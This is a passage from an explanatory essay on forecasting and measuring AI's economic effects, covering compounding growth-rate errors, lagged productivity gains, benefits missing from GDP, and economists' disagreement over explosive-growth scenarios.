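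Errors in a growth rate also compound when forecasters extend it over several years. The UK's AI revenue grew by 68% in 2024. Six more years at that rate would take it from £23.9 billion to about £540 billion in 2030, more than a tenth of what all British companies turn over today. But revenue at the companies already on the 2022 list probably grew by only 20% to 26% a year. At those rates the total would reach £71 billion to £96 billion. Revenue has no upper limit like the 100% limit on a use rate, so absurd projections are harder to spot.

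Producers also build ahead of demand. Carollo and colleagues attribute the surge in data centre investment partly to expected future sales. If customers adopt AI more slowly than companies expect, the producing sector will still have grown.

The computer boom is a precedent. Highfill and Samuels recall that economists eventually agreed that making computers was the main source of American productivity growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and that making and investing in IT accounted for over a quarter of economic growth. They found much less evidence of wider benefits to the industries that used computers.

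### Benefits that arrive late or not at all

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists took about 13 years to agree on how much computers had contributed. This was partly because computers took time to affect the economy and partly because the statistics left out some of their contribution. For example, BEA only began to count business software as investment in 1999.

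AI may cause a similar delay inside firms. Christina McElheran of the University of Toronto found that companies that use AI heavily first become about 1.3% less productive, then improve once they have adjusted (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Suppose Slatecheck's staff spend three months rebuilding their customer service around AI. They produce less software in that time, and the reorganisation doesn't count as output, even though it may benefit the company for years.

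Some of AI's benefits don't appear in GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) estimate in *Making AI Count* that about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in May 2025, so the value to the other 97% hardly appears in consumer spending. Statisticians also often value public services by what they cost, so if a hospital uses AI to catch more cancers with the same staff, its measured output may stay the same.

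GDP can fall when a service improves. If a customer pays £50 for AI to check a contract instead of £500 for a lawyer to do it, GDP is £450 lower until the customer spends the savings on something else. Coyle and Poquiz expect cases like this to become more common as AI takes over administrative work.

Economists disagree about whether AI's benefits are already visible in productivity data. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had little effect on American productivity so far, and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI in data that statisticians had revised sharply upwards by March 2026. According to the abstract of MS2Discovery's 2026 talk *AI as an Innovation*, AI is already visible because software and software research contributed half of US labour productivity growth from 2017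 to 2024. But most software isn't AI, and most of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

### Will better models break the curve?

Past adoption may be a poor guide to future adoption if the technology changes as it spreads. Firms that used AI in 2018 mostly used machine learning for narrow tasks, so fitting one curve through them and the chatbot users of 2026 combines the adoption of two different products. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that each new generation of AI raises the ceiling, so a single curve is bound to be too low. It instead uses three overlapping curves, for machine learning, generative AI and autonomous AI. But the heights of the three curves add up to a total fixed in advance, so the extra curves add no information about the ceiling.

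The more radical view is that AI will speed up its own development. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could cause explosive growth within three years. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, American GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030. Very little of that growth comes from faster research, because their model assumes that physical work still holds research back and omits some ways AI could improve itself. They describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

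In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively but expect GDP to follow slowly. Growth above 10% would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy, and they think such growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

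More information about AI's abilities might not settle the disagreement over its economic effects. Cunningham (2025) argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, and found that they disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Economists expected growth of only about 3.5% a year even if AI came to outperform people at most tasks by 2030. Evidence on how businesses use AI and what they gain from it would probably narrow these differences more than another test of the models.

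That evidence will be hard to interpret if the surveys keep changing. If better models sped up adoption, use might jump from 10% to 17% in a year, and the forecast of 50% within two years might be right. But a change in the survey question alone could produce the same jump. Highfill and Samuels recommend that the Census Bureau keep its questions the same from year to year. When it has to change one, asking both versions for a while would let forecasters separate real growth from the effect of the new question.
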